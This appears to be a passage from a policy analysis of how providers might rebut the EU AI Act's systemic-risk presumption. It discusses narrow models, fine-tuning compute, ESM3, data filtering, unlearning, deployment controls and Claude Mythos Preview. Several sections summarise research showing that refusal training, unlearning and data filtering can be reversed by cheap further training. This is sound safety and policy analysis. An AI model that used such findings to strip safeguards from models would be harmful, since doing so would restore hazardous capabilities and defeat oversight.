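Burden and colleagues tested the method only on language models, so their results don't show how a transcription model, the kind whose provider would need the method most, would score. Their proposal also does not represent the Commission's position. The instruction test in step 2 is still useful to a provider because it is cheap to run and an official can easily repeat it.

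### Why a narrow purpose can exempt a system but not a model

According to the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A system's risk classification depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. For example, a system is high-risk if it is intended for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness.

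The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, makes classification under Annex III depend only on whether a system's intended purpose includes a listed use.

A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm. The law firm William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* lists the four possible grounds:

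- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something that a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them.
- It performs a preparatory task.

Another law firm, Freshfields, gives two examples of narrow procedural tasks: turning unstructured data into structured data, and sorting documents into predefined categories. A tool that sorts the papers attached to a benefit application into payslips, leases and identity documents could therefore be exempt, as long as its output does not materially influence the decision on the application. The provider assesses this itself and registers the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption.

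Article 6(3), which covers narrow procedural tasks, applies only to AI systems, so a model provider cannot rely on it by showing that customers use the model only to sort documents. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model by what it can do "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and Article 52(2) refers to the model's own characteristics, which a description of its use does not change.

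Treating models differently from systems also makes practical sense. A document-sorting system is a finished product with limited functions, but the model inside it may be able to do far more. Any other company that builds on the model can use those capabilities, and so can anyone who steals it. A provider can also quickly rewrite its statement of purpose without changing the model.

Even for AI systems, where the rules are based on purpose, the provider's stated purpose doesn't always decide the classification. The European Commission warns in the draft that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. It also assesses connected components as a whole, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. A disclaimer is even less likely to work under rules based on capability.

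The best argument for a restricted model relies on the last part of the definition, under which a general-purpose model "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems". Burden and colleagues mention that some form of cryptographic verification might tie a capable model to one system, such as a particular robot. Its provider could then argue that the model can't be integrated into a variety of systems. However, this restriction would leave the model's abilities unchanged, and the Commission would probably treat it as a mitigation.

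### A speech model trained from scratch

Suppose a company trains a transcription model from scratch with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is twice the threshold for systemic risk and 20 times the compute in the Commission's transcription example. If transcription is the only task the model can do competently, it is not general-purpose, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

The company started from scratch, which is important because a transcription model built from a language model's weights might have kept some of the language model's other abilities.

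The provider should describe its training data in detail, because an official could reasonably ask whether the provider had really used all this compute on transcription or had also trained the model on ordinary text. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters would have to process about 33 trillion tokens to use that much compute. If one second of speech came to 25 tokens, that would be more than 40,000 years of recordings, including repeats.

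The simplest test is to speak an instruction to the model, such as "Translate the next sentence into French", or a question, such as "What is 17 times 24?" A pure transcription model writes down the words, while a more general model translates the sentence or answers the question. The tester should also try worked examples, because some models can learn a new task from examples even if they ignore instructions. The tester should run these tests on the model itself, since the finished product may hide some of the model's abilities.

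A model that transcribes speech in a hundred languages probably still does only a narrow range of things, even if it also adds punctuation and marks who is speaking. The provider's case would be harder to make if the model could also translate and write summaries, and would probably fail if it could competently answer questions on many subjects.

If the model passes, its provider has a very strong case, because the Commission has already accepted the same reasoning for the same kind of model. The provider would still be wise to notify the Commission and add a capability argument as a fallback, because it could be fined if the Commission considers the model general-purpose. The fallback should also be strong, since a model that can't answer a simple question is far less capable than the most advanced general-purpose models.

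### A language model specialised for medical coding

Medical coding means translating doctors' notes into the standard codes that hospitals use for billing and statistics. Suppose a company trains the 120-billion-parameter example model further on two billion tokens of notes and codes, and the finished product only suggests codes.

If the company is the provider of the example model, specialising it does not create a new model, because a provider's own fine-tuning is part of the same model's lifecycle. Selling only the coding product and keeping the model in-house doesn't help either, because the European Commission considers a model to be on the market when its provider builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU.

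A different rule applies if an independent software company specialises the model. It becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission assumes this when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, the limit and the compute for the medical training are:

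$$\text{limit} = \frac{1.08 \times 10^{25}}{3} = 3.6 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

$$\text{medical training} \approx 6 \times (1.2 \times 10^{11}) \times (2 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

The medical training uses only about one 2,500th of the limit. The software company would have to train the model on five trillion tokens to reach the limit. The company therefore does not take on the duties of a model provider, but its work also does not change the classification of the original provider's model.

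If the software company doesn't know and can't estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently exceed the limit.

A company that exceeds the compute limit when modifying a model with systemic risk has to notify the Commission, which presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. So the more compute a company uses to narrow such a model, the more likely it is to become the provider of a model with systemic risk, even if the model has lost many of its abilities. The company would then have to show that the model has lost them.

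It would be difficult for a company to show that fine-tuning has left a model able to do only a narrow range of things, because fine-tuning does not systematically erase what a model has already learned. Heavy training on one task can make a model worse at others, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting, but the size of the loss depends on the model, the data and the training method. The company would have to measure the loss by running the same tests on the original and the specialised model.

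In the results from Burden and colleagues, GPT-4o has an average score of 3.90. If a model with that score fell to 3.63, it would match Llama 3.2 90B, which is still plainly general-purpose. Even a fall to 2.30 would only bring it to the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general chatbot model. The specialised model would probably have to lose much more than that before anyone could reasonably call it narrow.

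Low scores might not prove that a model is narrow either. A model that answers every question with a billing code may only have learned to respond that way. If a few examples or a short round of further training restore its ability to write programs or explain chemistry, it never lost that ability. Anyone who claims that a model has become narrow should therefore try to restore its abilities and report how much effort it took. Deliberately removing dangerous knowledge raises the same problem, since the knowledge may be recoverable.

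The generality argument is therefore weak for an ordinary fine-tuned language model. The example model's provider would do better to argue that the model is well behind the most advanced ones, and the medical specialisation adds little to that argument.

### A narrow model can still be dangerous

A model with only a few abilities may still be dangerous if one of them is, for example, designing proteins. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models that work with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function. The user supplies some of this information and the model fills in the rest. This can help scientists design vaccines and treatments, but it might also help someone design a biological weapon.

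Anyone can download the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The other two, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, are available only through an online service with safety filters.

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. Such partial help can matter because the attacker has to succeed at every step. If the chance of success were 50% at each of seven independent steps, the overall chance would be about 0.8%. Raising it to 60% at four of the steps would double the total:

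$$0.5^7 \approx 0.8\% \qquad 0.5^3 \times 0.6^4 \approx 1.6\%$$

These probabilities are invented. If the attacker had only a 1% chance at one of the other three steps, the same help would still double the overall chance of success, but only from about 0.016% to 0.032%. The danger therefore depends heavily on the steps where ESM3 doesn't help.

Despite the title of their paper, Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the current rules do not meaningfully cover ESM3. The model does not generate human language, and it resembles the Commission's example of a model for physical systems. They think that it *should* have the duties for systemic risk, and suggest four ways to achieve this:

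- The Commission could read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk.
- It could revise the Guidelines to include models that perform many tasks within one specialised field.
- The EU could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate dangerous models that are not general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls or the proposed Biotech Act.

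The Act gives them some support. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters as general if the developer trained them on a large amount of data with self-supervision, a method that takes the correct answers from the data itself. Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development. Annex XIII, which sets out the criteria for designation, lists biological sequences as an example of model inputs and outputs.

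Annex XIII is probably their best evidence, since the legislators clearly had biological models in mind. But a general-purpose language model may also be able to process biological sequences, so the Annex's example of such sequences is useful even if the Act excludes models that handle only proteins.

Their argument about the range of tasks is weaker. Predicting a protein's structure, generating a new sequence and identifying a function are distinct tasks for a biologist, but they are all within one field. If variety within one field were enough, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and storms could be general-purpose too, and the Commission's exclusion would cover very little. ESM3 would also probably fail the instruction test in Burden and colleagues' framework, because nobody can ask it to do anything unrelated to proteins.

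The compute figure also looks wrong. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens. The standard approximation gives a much lower figure:

$$6 \times (1.4 \times 10^9) \times (7.71 \times 10^{11}) \approx 6.5 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

The published figure is about 165 times higher than this estimate. It probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters, for which the same calculation gives a much closer 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The distinction matters because Qureshi and colleagues are mainly concerned about the version that anyone can download. That version is below the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's rule of thumb unless its developer went through the training data more than 15 times. Every version is far below 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption of high-impact capabilities does not apply and the provider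 does not need to rebut it.

The evidence of danger is also limited. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on the model's documentation and did not test whether ESM3 helps anyone complete a step. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and that researchers disagree about how much biological tools add to real-world risk. Their paper makes a reasonable case for closing a gap in the law, but a weak one for classifying ESM3 under the current law. Amending the Act would take longer than designating the model, but it would not require the Commission to call a protein model general-purpose.

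The gap benefits providers of narrow models. Under the current Guidelines, even a protein model trained with 10^26 FLOP would probably avoid the presumption, however dangerous it was. But the Commission can change the Guidelines without new legislation. If it decided that performing many tasks within one field was enough to make a model general-purpose, the presumption would cover the protein model, and its provider would have to address the biological risk directly. The capability argument would then be hard to make, because a specialised model of that size would probably be among the best at designing proteins.

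## Arguing from safeguards built into the model

The Commission does not accept mitigations as grounds for an exemption, so a provider that wants credit for its safety work has to ask whether each safeguard changes what the model *can* do or only what it *will* do. A model that never learned virology can't help anyone with it, but one that learned virology and was later trained to decline questions about it still has the knowledge.

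| Safeguard | What it changes | Likely status under Article 52(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitoring around the model | What reaches the user | Mitigation |
| Training the model to refuse | Which requests the model answers | Mitigation |
| Removing knowledge after training | How easily the model can use what it learned | Probably a mitigation |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | What the model learns | Disputed, but arguably a characteristic |

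### Filters and refusals

A filter is usually a separate program that scans the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks whatever it classifies as dangerous. Monitoring means watching how people use the model and stepping in when something looks suspicious. Neither changes the model's parameters, so neither seems to be a characteristic of the model.

Refusal training changes the model's parameters by rewarding it for declining dangerous requests, often on the basis of human ratings of its answers. A provider can therefore call refusals a characteristic of the model, but this does little to strengthen its argument. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) groups refusal training with output filters because both restrict what the model produces and leave the underlying capability intact. Researchers have repeatedly found that a small amount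 of further training can undo refusals, which suggests that the knowledge is still in the model.

A provider that wants to rely on refusals would do better to challenge paragraph 40 openly than to argue that refusals are not mitigations.

### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

Leaving material out of the training data is more promising. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens. They trained one model on all the data and the others on versions without biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

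The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a list of suspicious scientific words. If a document contained at least two of them, a small language model classified it as dangerous or as ordinary biology. The procedure took less than 1% of the compute used for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and dropped every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.

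O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions to test knowledge of harmless topics related to weapons, rather than of actual weapons. A model could score 46% on the original questions by always choosing the longest answer. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side. Random guessing scores about 25% on both tests.

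| Test | No filter | Strict filter throughout | Strict filter, then two-stage filter in the final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder test, while their general scores barely changed. On the multiple-choice test, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn shortcuts for answering such questions, but a provider can't assume that an official will accept this explanation for the provider's model.

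O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the models would stay ignorant by training them further on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers concede that this is not much training in absolute terms. They think collecting good data may be harder for an attacker, since the test questions and documents used in the study cost more than $200,000 to produce.

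Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. This matters for a rebuttal because the Commission asks about expected tool use, and a model with web search can look up some of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a model may add little to the danger, because a person could use the same search tool directly. That is less reassuring if the model is much better than the person at understanding what it finds.

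### Whether filtering works in larger models

Training one of the "Deep Ignorance" models took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a 300th of the threshold for presuming systemic risk. A provider whose model is above the threshold therefore has to argue from much smaller models. Filtering seems to become more effective as models grow, which helps that argument.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared filtering out whole documents with filtering out individual tokens, which can remove the medical phrases from a useful article and keep the rest. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document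 filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology, a related subject, and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

This way of measuring the effect suits the AI Act, because it expresses a gap in knowledge in the same unit as the threshold. If the factor of 7,000 held for the example model, its ability in the filtered subject would be that of a model trained with about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP:

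$$\frac{1.08 \times 10^{25}}{7{,}000} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{21}$$

Nobody has shown that it holds at that size, and predicting text is very different from practical skill. But a provider could run the same comparison on a series of smaller models and extrapolate the results, as it would for any other capability forecast.

Large developers filter their training data but publish little about it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a test of harmful capabilities, this cut the model's accuracy above random guessing by 33% while preserving its useful abilities. The model therefore kept most of its lead over guessing, which suggests it still had some harmful knowledge. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025)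 quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for its open-weights model. In the same article, Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind "Deep Ignorance", complains that companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. A provider that wants credit for filtering would have to give the Commission far more detail than companies usually publish.

### Biological models trained without viruses

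Developers of biological models have released models trained on filtered data. The genome model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the training data for the open version of ESM3 excluded a large set of viral proteins. Biology suits this method because it is easier to tell whether a sequence comes from a virus than whether an article is dangerous.

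In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of protein model at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their predicted effect on a protein, and the score was the correlation between that ranking and laboratory results. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model but only 0.071 for the filtered one. Filtering therefore removed about two-thirds of the improvement on viral proteins, while on other proteins the two models improved about equally.

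Further training restored nearly all of the lost ability for less than $100 of computing, even in the largest model, although the cost rose with model size. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) likewise reports that the filtering in Evo 2 did not withstand further training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard in "Deep Ignorance" would also cost less than $100 in computing, for someone who already had suitable data and the necessary skill.

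These tests measure how well a model handles viral proteins, and Maiwald and colleagues warn that no benchmark yet translates such scores into biological risk. A provider can use the results to show that filtering lowers a capability, but not that the remaining capability is safe.

### Removing knowledge after training

A developer can also train a model on unfiltered data and then try to remove the dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning. One method trains the model further until its internal representation of the dangerous subject looks random. Another, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's processing of dangerous text while leaving its processing of harmless text unchanged.

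Unlearning can look as good as filtering until the model is trained further. In the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, and it made the model worse at using dangerous information that a user supplied. But the knowledge soon came back with further training, even on material unrelated to biology. Companies routinely train models further for their own purposes, so a customer could undo this safeguard without meaning to.

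Filtering lasts better than unlearning, but how much better depends on whether tokens or documents are filtered. Rathi and Radford found that recovering the knowledge took 13 times as much further training after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Unlearning was easier to reverse in both comparisons, which suggests that it mostly hides knowledge the model still has. An official would be right to treat unlearning as a mitigation unless the provider could show that the model relearns the subject about as slowly as a model that never encountered it.

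Roland and colleagues propose an approach in between, which adds small modules to the model and directs most of what it learns from, say, virology papers into one of them. The developer can then switch that module off. They tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in a model with 800 million parameters, and studied how the effect scales in models with up to 5 billion. Switching off a module worked nearly as well as filtering the data and resisted a limited amount of further training about equally well.

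What the provider does with the module would matter for a rebuttal. If it permanently deletes the module before release, the model is much like a filtered one. If it keeps the module for trusted customers, the ability still exists and the provider is controlling access to it. Since both versions come from one large training run, the Commission would regard them as the same model and would probably assess the version with every module switched on.

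### Is data filtering a characteristic or a mitigation?

The Guidelines support both answers, since they treat data curation as evidence about capability but exclude mitigations. Ordinary usage favours calling data filtering a mitigation. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures, lists data curation as a mitigation alongside unlearning, training for harmlessness, and filters on inputs and outputs. O'Brien and colleagues call their own filtering a safeguard. An official could reasonably say that anything a provider does to reduce risk, at any stage, is a mitigation.

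But a measure's purpose is a poor test of what the model is like. Suppose two companies train identical models on identical data, none of which covers virology. One company removed the virology for safety, and the other bought a collection of texts that never had any. The two models have the same parameters and pose the same risks. It would be odd if the second company could rely on its model's lack of virology knowledge and the first could not. Article 52(2) refers to the model's characteristics, which are the same in both cases.

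The provider can also point out that it normally chooses its data before the large pre-training run that starts the model's lifecycle, whereas unlearning and refusal training come later, within the period in which Article 55 requires mitigation. This helps only a little, because paragraph 40 does not limit mitigations to the lifecycle, and some filtering happens later in training.

One worry is that Article 55 would defeat its own purpose if a safeguard could end the duty to have safeguards. This worry is weaker for data filtering than for output filters. A provider can switch off an output filter overnight, but to undo data filtering it has to retrain the model. If its exemption rested on the model lacking the filtered knowledge, it would also have to notify the Commission of the change.

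On balance, a gap in a model's knowledge should count as a characteristic even if the provider created it on purpose. Winning this argument achieves little for a leading model, though, because good filtering lowers one capability and leaves the general level intact. The model still matches the best models in most respects and very probably still has high-impact capabilities, so its provider would also have to make the risk argument for every other systemic risk.

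Filtering training data is unlikely to help with every systemic risk. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which a model picks up from a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Harmful manipulation and loss of control seem closer to general tendencies than to precise knowledge such as virology. Cyber offence does depend on knowledge, but a model needs much of the same knowledge to program well, so removing it would probably weaken a skill that customers want.

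The example model, which is about 14 months behind the leaders, would benefit more. Its provider already has a good capability argument, and the main remaining doubt is whether the model has one dangerous skill despite a low average score. A poor score in hazardous biology answers that doubt for biology. Describing the filtering makes the score more believable because it gives the Commission an explanation other than careless testing. The provider should present the score first, then the filtering as the explanation for it. It should also report how much material it removed, how often the filter made mistakes, and how smaller models performed with and without the filtering.

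### What changes when the weights are public

If a provider publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and change it. The provider's filters and monitoring stay on its servers. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same experiments, refusal training and input filters could plausibly work only when people use the model through interfaces that the developer monitors. The provider also can't recall the copies if it later discovers that a safeguard has failed. For an open model, an argument from refusals or filters therefore fails even if the Commission is wrong about paragraph 40, because the provider can't show that the safeguards will still be in place when someone uses the model.

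Data filtering holds up better after a model is published, but O'Brien himself writes on the forum LessWrong that it is insufficient on its own for open models. He worries that companies treat it as a robust solution, and he expects aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable. This is consistent with the finding that larger models lose more from filtering. A larger model may know less about the missing subject than an unfiltered model of its size and still reason better than a smaller model about whatever a user gives it.

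The "Deep Ignorance" tests used 300 million tokens, about one 1,800th of the original training data. Restoring a model's missing knowledge on that scale would take far less than a third of the original compute, the threshold at which the Commission normally treats a modifier as a new provider. If the Commission had exempted the original model, nobody would have Article 55 duties for the restored one unless the Commission stepped in. This is a good reason for the Commission to be stricter with open models.

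A closed model is safer in this respect because outsiders can't retrain it freely. But the provider then relies on its own security and rules for customers, which are also mitigations.

### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

An evaluator has to switch off a model's refusals and filters to find out what it could do if they failed. Even that may not be enough when the provider claims that the model lacks the knowledge altogether, because a model can fail questions on a subject it has partly learned. Roland and colleagues therefore give each model the same small amount of further training on the removed subject and test it again. O'Brien and colleagues note that several researchers regard resistance to such tests as strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. They connect this with "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. A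 safety case based on inability is close to what Article 52(2) requires, so a provider that relies on filtering should include such tests.

### Where safeguards do count

Safeguards that help a rebuttal least, such as input and output filters, can be among the most useful once the Commission has classified the model. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, between 51% and 84% of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that filtering would reduce systemic risk effectively. The eight measures identified as priorities included filtering but not data curation. The experts were told to assume competent execution and oversight, so these figures apply only to well-run filters.

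Under Article 55(1), the provider can present all four kinds of safeguard as part of its risk mitigation. The European Commission expects such measures to be effective, adequate and proportionate to the risks. It accepts continuous work combined with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before important decisions about the model. A provider may be able to develop some mitigations once and apply them to all its models, which would make a good data filter or output filter cheaper for each further model.

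The Code of Practice reduces the work that comes with a systemic-risk classification if the provider shows that its model is similarly safe to another model, or safer, but it does not remove the classification. For a provider whose model is as capable as the leading models but has very strong safeguards, this relief may be a more realistic aim than rebutting the presumption.

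## Arguing from controlled deployment and limited reach

A provider can also leave its model unchanged and control who uses it, where and for what. It would then argue that even a very capable model can't do much damage across the EU if only a few trusted organisations have access.

| Control | What the provider limits | Is the model on the EU market? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers | Who may use the model | Yes, once one EU customer has it |
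| Staged release | How quickly access widens | Yes, from the first stage that includes the EU |
| Access only through an interface | Contact with the weights, which stay on the provider's servers | Yes, if EU customers can use the interface |
| Use limits in contracts | What customers may do with the model | Yes, if any customer is in the EU |
| On-premises use | Where the model runs, namely on the customer's own computers | Yes, if any customer is in the EU |
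| No offer in the EU | The countries where the model is available | Possibly not |

An interface here means an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends requests to the model on the provider's servers. This lets the provider watch for misuse and cut off a customer. If the customer instead runs the model on its own premises, its data stays there, but the provider can no longer see what the customer does with the model.

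A provider that withholds its model from the EU may not need to rebut the presumption. Other controls on deployment leave the presumption in force, and the Commission will probably treat them as mitigations, which it does not accept as grounds for an exemption. GGI, a network of professional-services firms, lists several of these controls among the measures suggested in guidance on systemic-risk mitigation: staged access, vetted users, API-only deployment, monitoring for misuse and restrictions on publishing a model's parameters.

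### Staying off the EU market

The duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. According to the European Commission, a company does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Offering the model through an API or a cloud service counts, as does copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so a provider that sells its model to a single bank in Vienna has very probably placed it on the market.

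A company that keeps its model out of the EU does not need to rebut the presumption, but it has to do more than turn away European customers. Suppose a Californian developer sells its model to a Canadian software company, which builds the model into a product and sells the product in Germany. The Commission would treat the model as being on the EU market and the Californian developer as its provider. The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. The Canadian company would then become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

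Keeping a model in-house may not be enough either. In the Commission's view, a company can place a model on the market by using it internally, if what it offers to others depends on that use or the use affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that doesn't sell access to its newest model but uses it to run an online service for European customers could be placing it on the market in this sense.

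Delaying a model's EU launch is also different from excluding the EU. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) argues that the Act applies as early as pre-training if the developer plans to offer the model in the EU. If this is right, a developer that plans to launch in Europe a year after its American launch is subject to the Act during that year.

Keeping the model off the EU market is the most legally reliable of these controls, but the provider gives up all the revenue the model could earn there.

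### How the Act treats reach

The Act mentions reach in several places, and each time wide reach makes classification more likely. No provision removes a model from the category because few people use it.

| Provision | Role of wide reach | What remains if reach is low |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(65), definition of systemic risk | One way for a risk to have a significant impact on the market | Foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society |
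| Recital 110 | Systemic risk increases with it | Risk also increases with capability |
| Recital 111 | An alternative ground for considering that a model presents systemic risks | High-impact capabilities are enough |
| Annex XIII, point (f) | The Commission presumes a high market impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | The other criteria in the annex |
| Annex XIII, point (g) | The number of registered end users counts, with no fixed figure | The other criteria in the annex |

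Under the text in Holistic AI's *Annex XIII*, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once the provider has made it "available to" 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. That seems to refer to access, so companies with accounts would count even if they rarely used them. The annex does not presume the opposite for a model with 50 business users.

The annex also lists size, data, compute, types of input and output, and capabilities. The European Commission says in a preliminary answer about AI agents that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive for designation. The Commission could therefore designate a model with very few users because of what it can do on its own.

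Recital 110 gives a provider its best support, because if systemic risk increases with reach, limiting reach should reduce it. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the recital also lists release and distribution strategies among the factors that can influence systemic risk, so the legislators evidently thought that a careful release could make a model less risky.

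Systemic risk increases with both a model's capability and its reach, so it can remain high when only reach is low. Showing that limited reach lowers the risk is therefore not enough to rebut the presumption. The rebuttal must also rest on the model's own characteristics, which do not include how many customers it has.

### The Joint Research Centre's study of reach

The Act does not define reach or explain how to count users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another of the external studies for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a method. It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a given model. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers who send requests through an API, but not people who read an article without knowing that a model wrote it. Counting such readers would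 put almost every internet user within reach of every major model.

Their basic measure is the number of users who send more than a set number of requests to a specific model within a given period, such as a month. The minimum should be higher than one request, to exclude people who only tried the model once. If a website doesn't require registration, the company running it would count IP addresses instead, which is less accurate because one person can use several.

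User counts from APIs can be far too low, because a company with a million customers may send all their questions through one account, which the API provider would count as one user. Röttger and colleagues therefore want both API providers and the companies that run websites and apps to report their user numbers. This would count some people twice, but they expect the effect to be negligible.

They reject two easier methods. Downloads, search volume and press coverage measure a model's popularity, but not how many people in the EU use it in a given month. Surveys don't work well because most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

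Every month, each company that makes models available to enough people would send the authority a standard file with its user numbers for each model, and the authority would add up the figures from all companies. Röttger and colleagues think a reporting threshold in the thousands of users is plausible and would cover hundreds of companies. The threshold at which reach becomes relevant to systemic risk would be much higher, perhaps in the millions. Nobody has the data to set either threshold yet, so they suggest collecting reports for several months first. They leave open whether the Act allows the authority to demand such reports.

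The study is most useful to a provider for the way it divides the risks. Röttger and colleagues connect reach mainly with a model's biases:

- **Political bias**, such as a tendency to argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it.
- **Social bias**, such as stories that repeat gender stereotypes.
- **Cultural bias**, such as a preference for American norms.
- **Misinformation**, such as wrong answers about climate change.

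Millions of biased answers could gradually change what a society believes, even if each one hardly matters. A model can have this effect without being among the most advanced. Röttger and colleagues think such risks are "almost certainly materialising right now", but they offer no measurements of the effect.

The study instead links cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to capability. A model with few users can still pose these risks, since one skilled attacker may be enough. Low reach therefore answers concerns about public opinion much better than concerns about weapons. The study does not cover use in critical settings such as healthcare, infrastructure and finance, where a model with few direct users may affect many people.

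### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, access went to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to another 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Mondaq reports that Anthropic wanted to reduce the risk of misuse, particularly for cybercrime, and to give defenders time to prepare.

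Mythos was very good at finding weaknesses in software and writing programs that exploit them. Farrell reports that it found thousands of vulnerabilities in important internet infrastructure. It was also the first model to complete, without human help, all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network designed by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute could not say for certain whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. By June, Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026) described the early fears as apparently overstated. That may support an argument that the actual danger was lower than first feared, but it does not show that Mythos was less capable than other leading models.

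The Commission's public statements were mostly about access and risk:

- **17 April.** The Commission said that Anthropic's cybersecurity models were "not yet available in the EU". Its spokesman Thomas Regnier added that the Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, requires it to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Landauro (2026), in *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*.
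- **4 May.** Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for the economy, said that Anthropic had briefed the Commission, which was assessing the implications in light of EU policies and legislation, according to Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026).
- **6 May.** Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told a parliamentary committee that Mythos had "significant capabilities" and that its progress in cybersecurity was linked to progress in its other capabilities. From 2 August, she said, Anthropic would be subject to her office's jurisdiction in order to operate in the EU, as reported by LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.
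- **7 May.** Regnier said that the issue was not whether the EU had access, but that it had laws for responding to such risks, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026).

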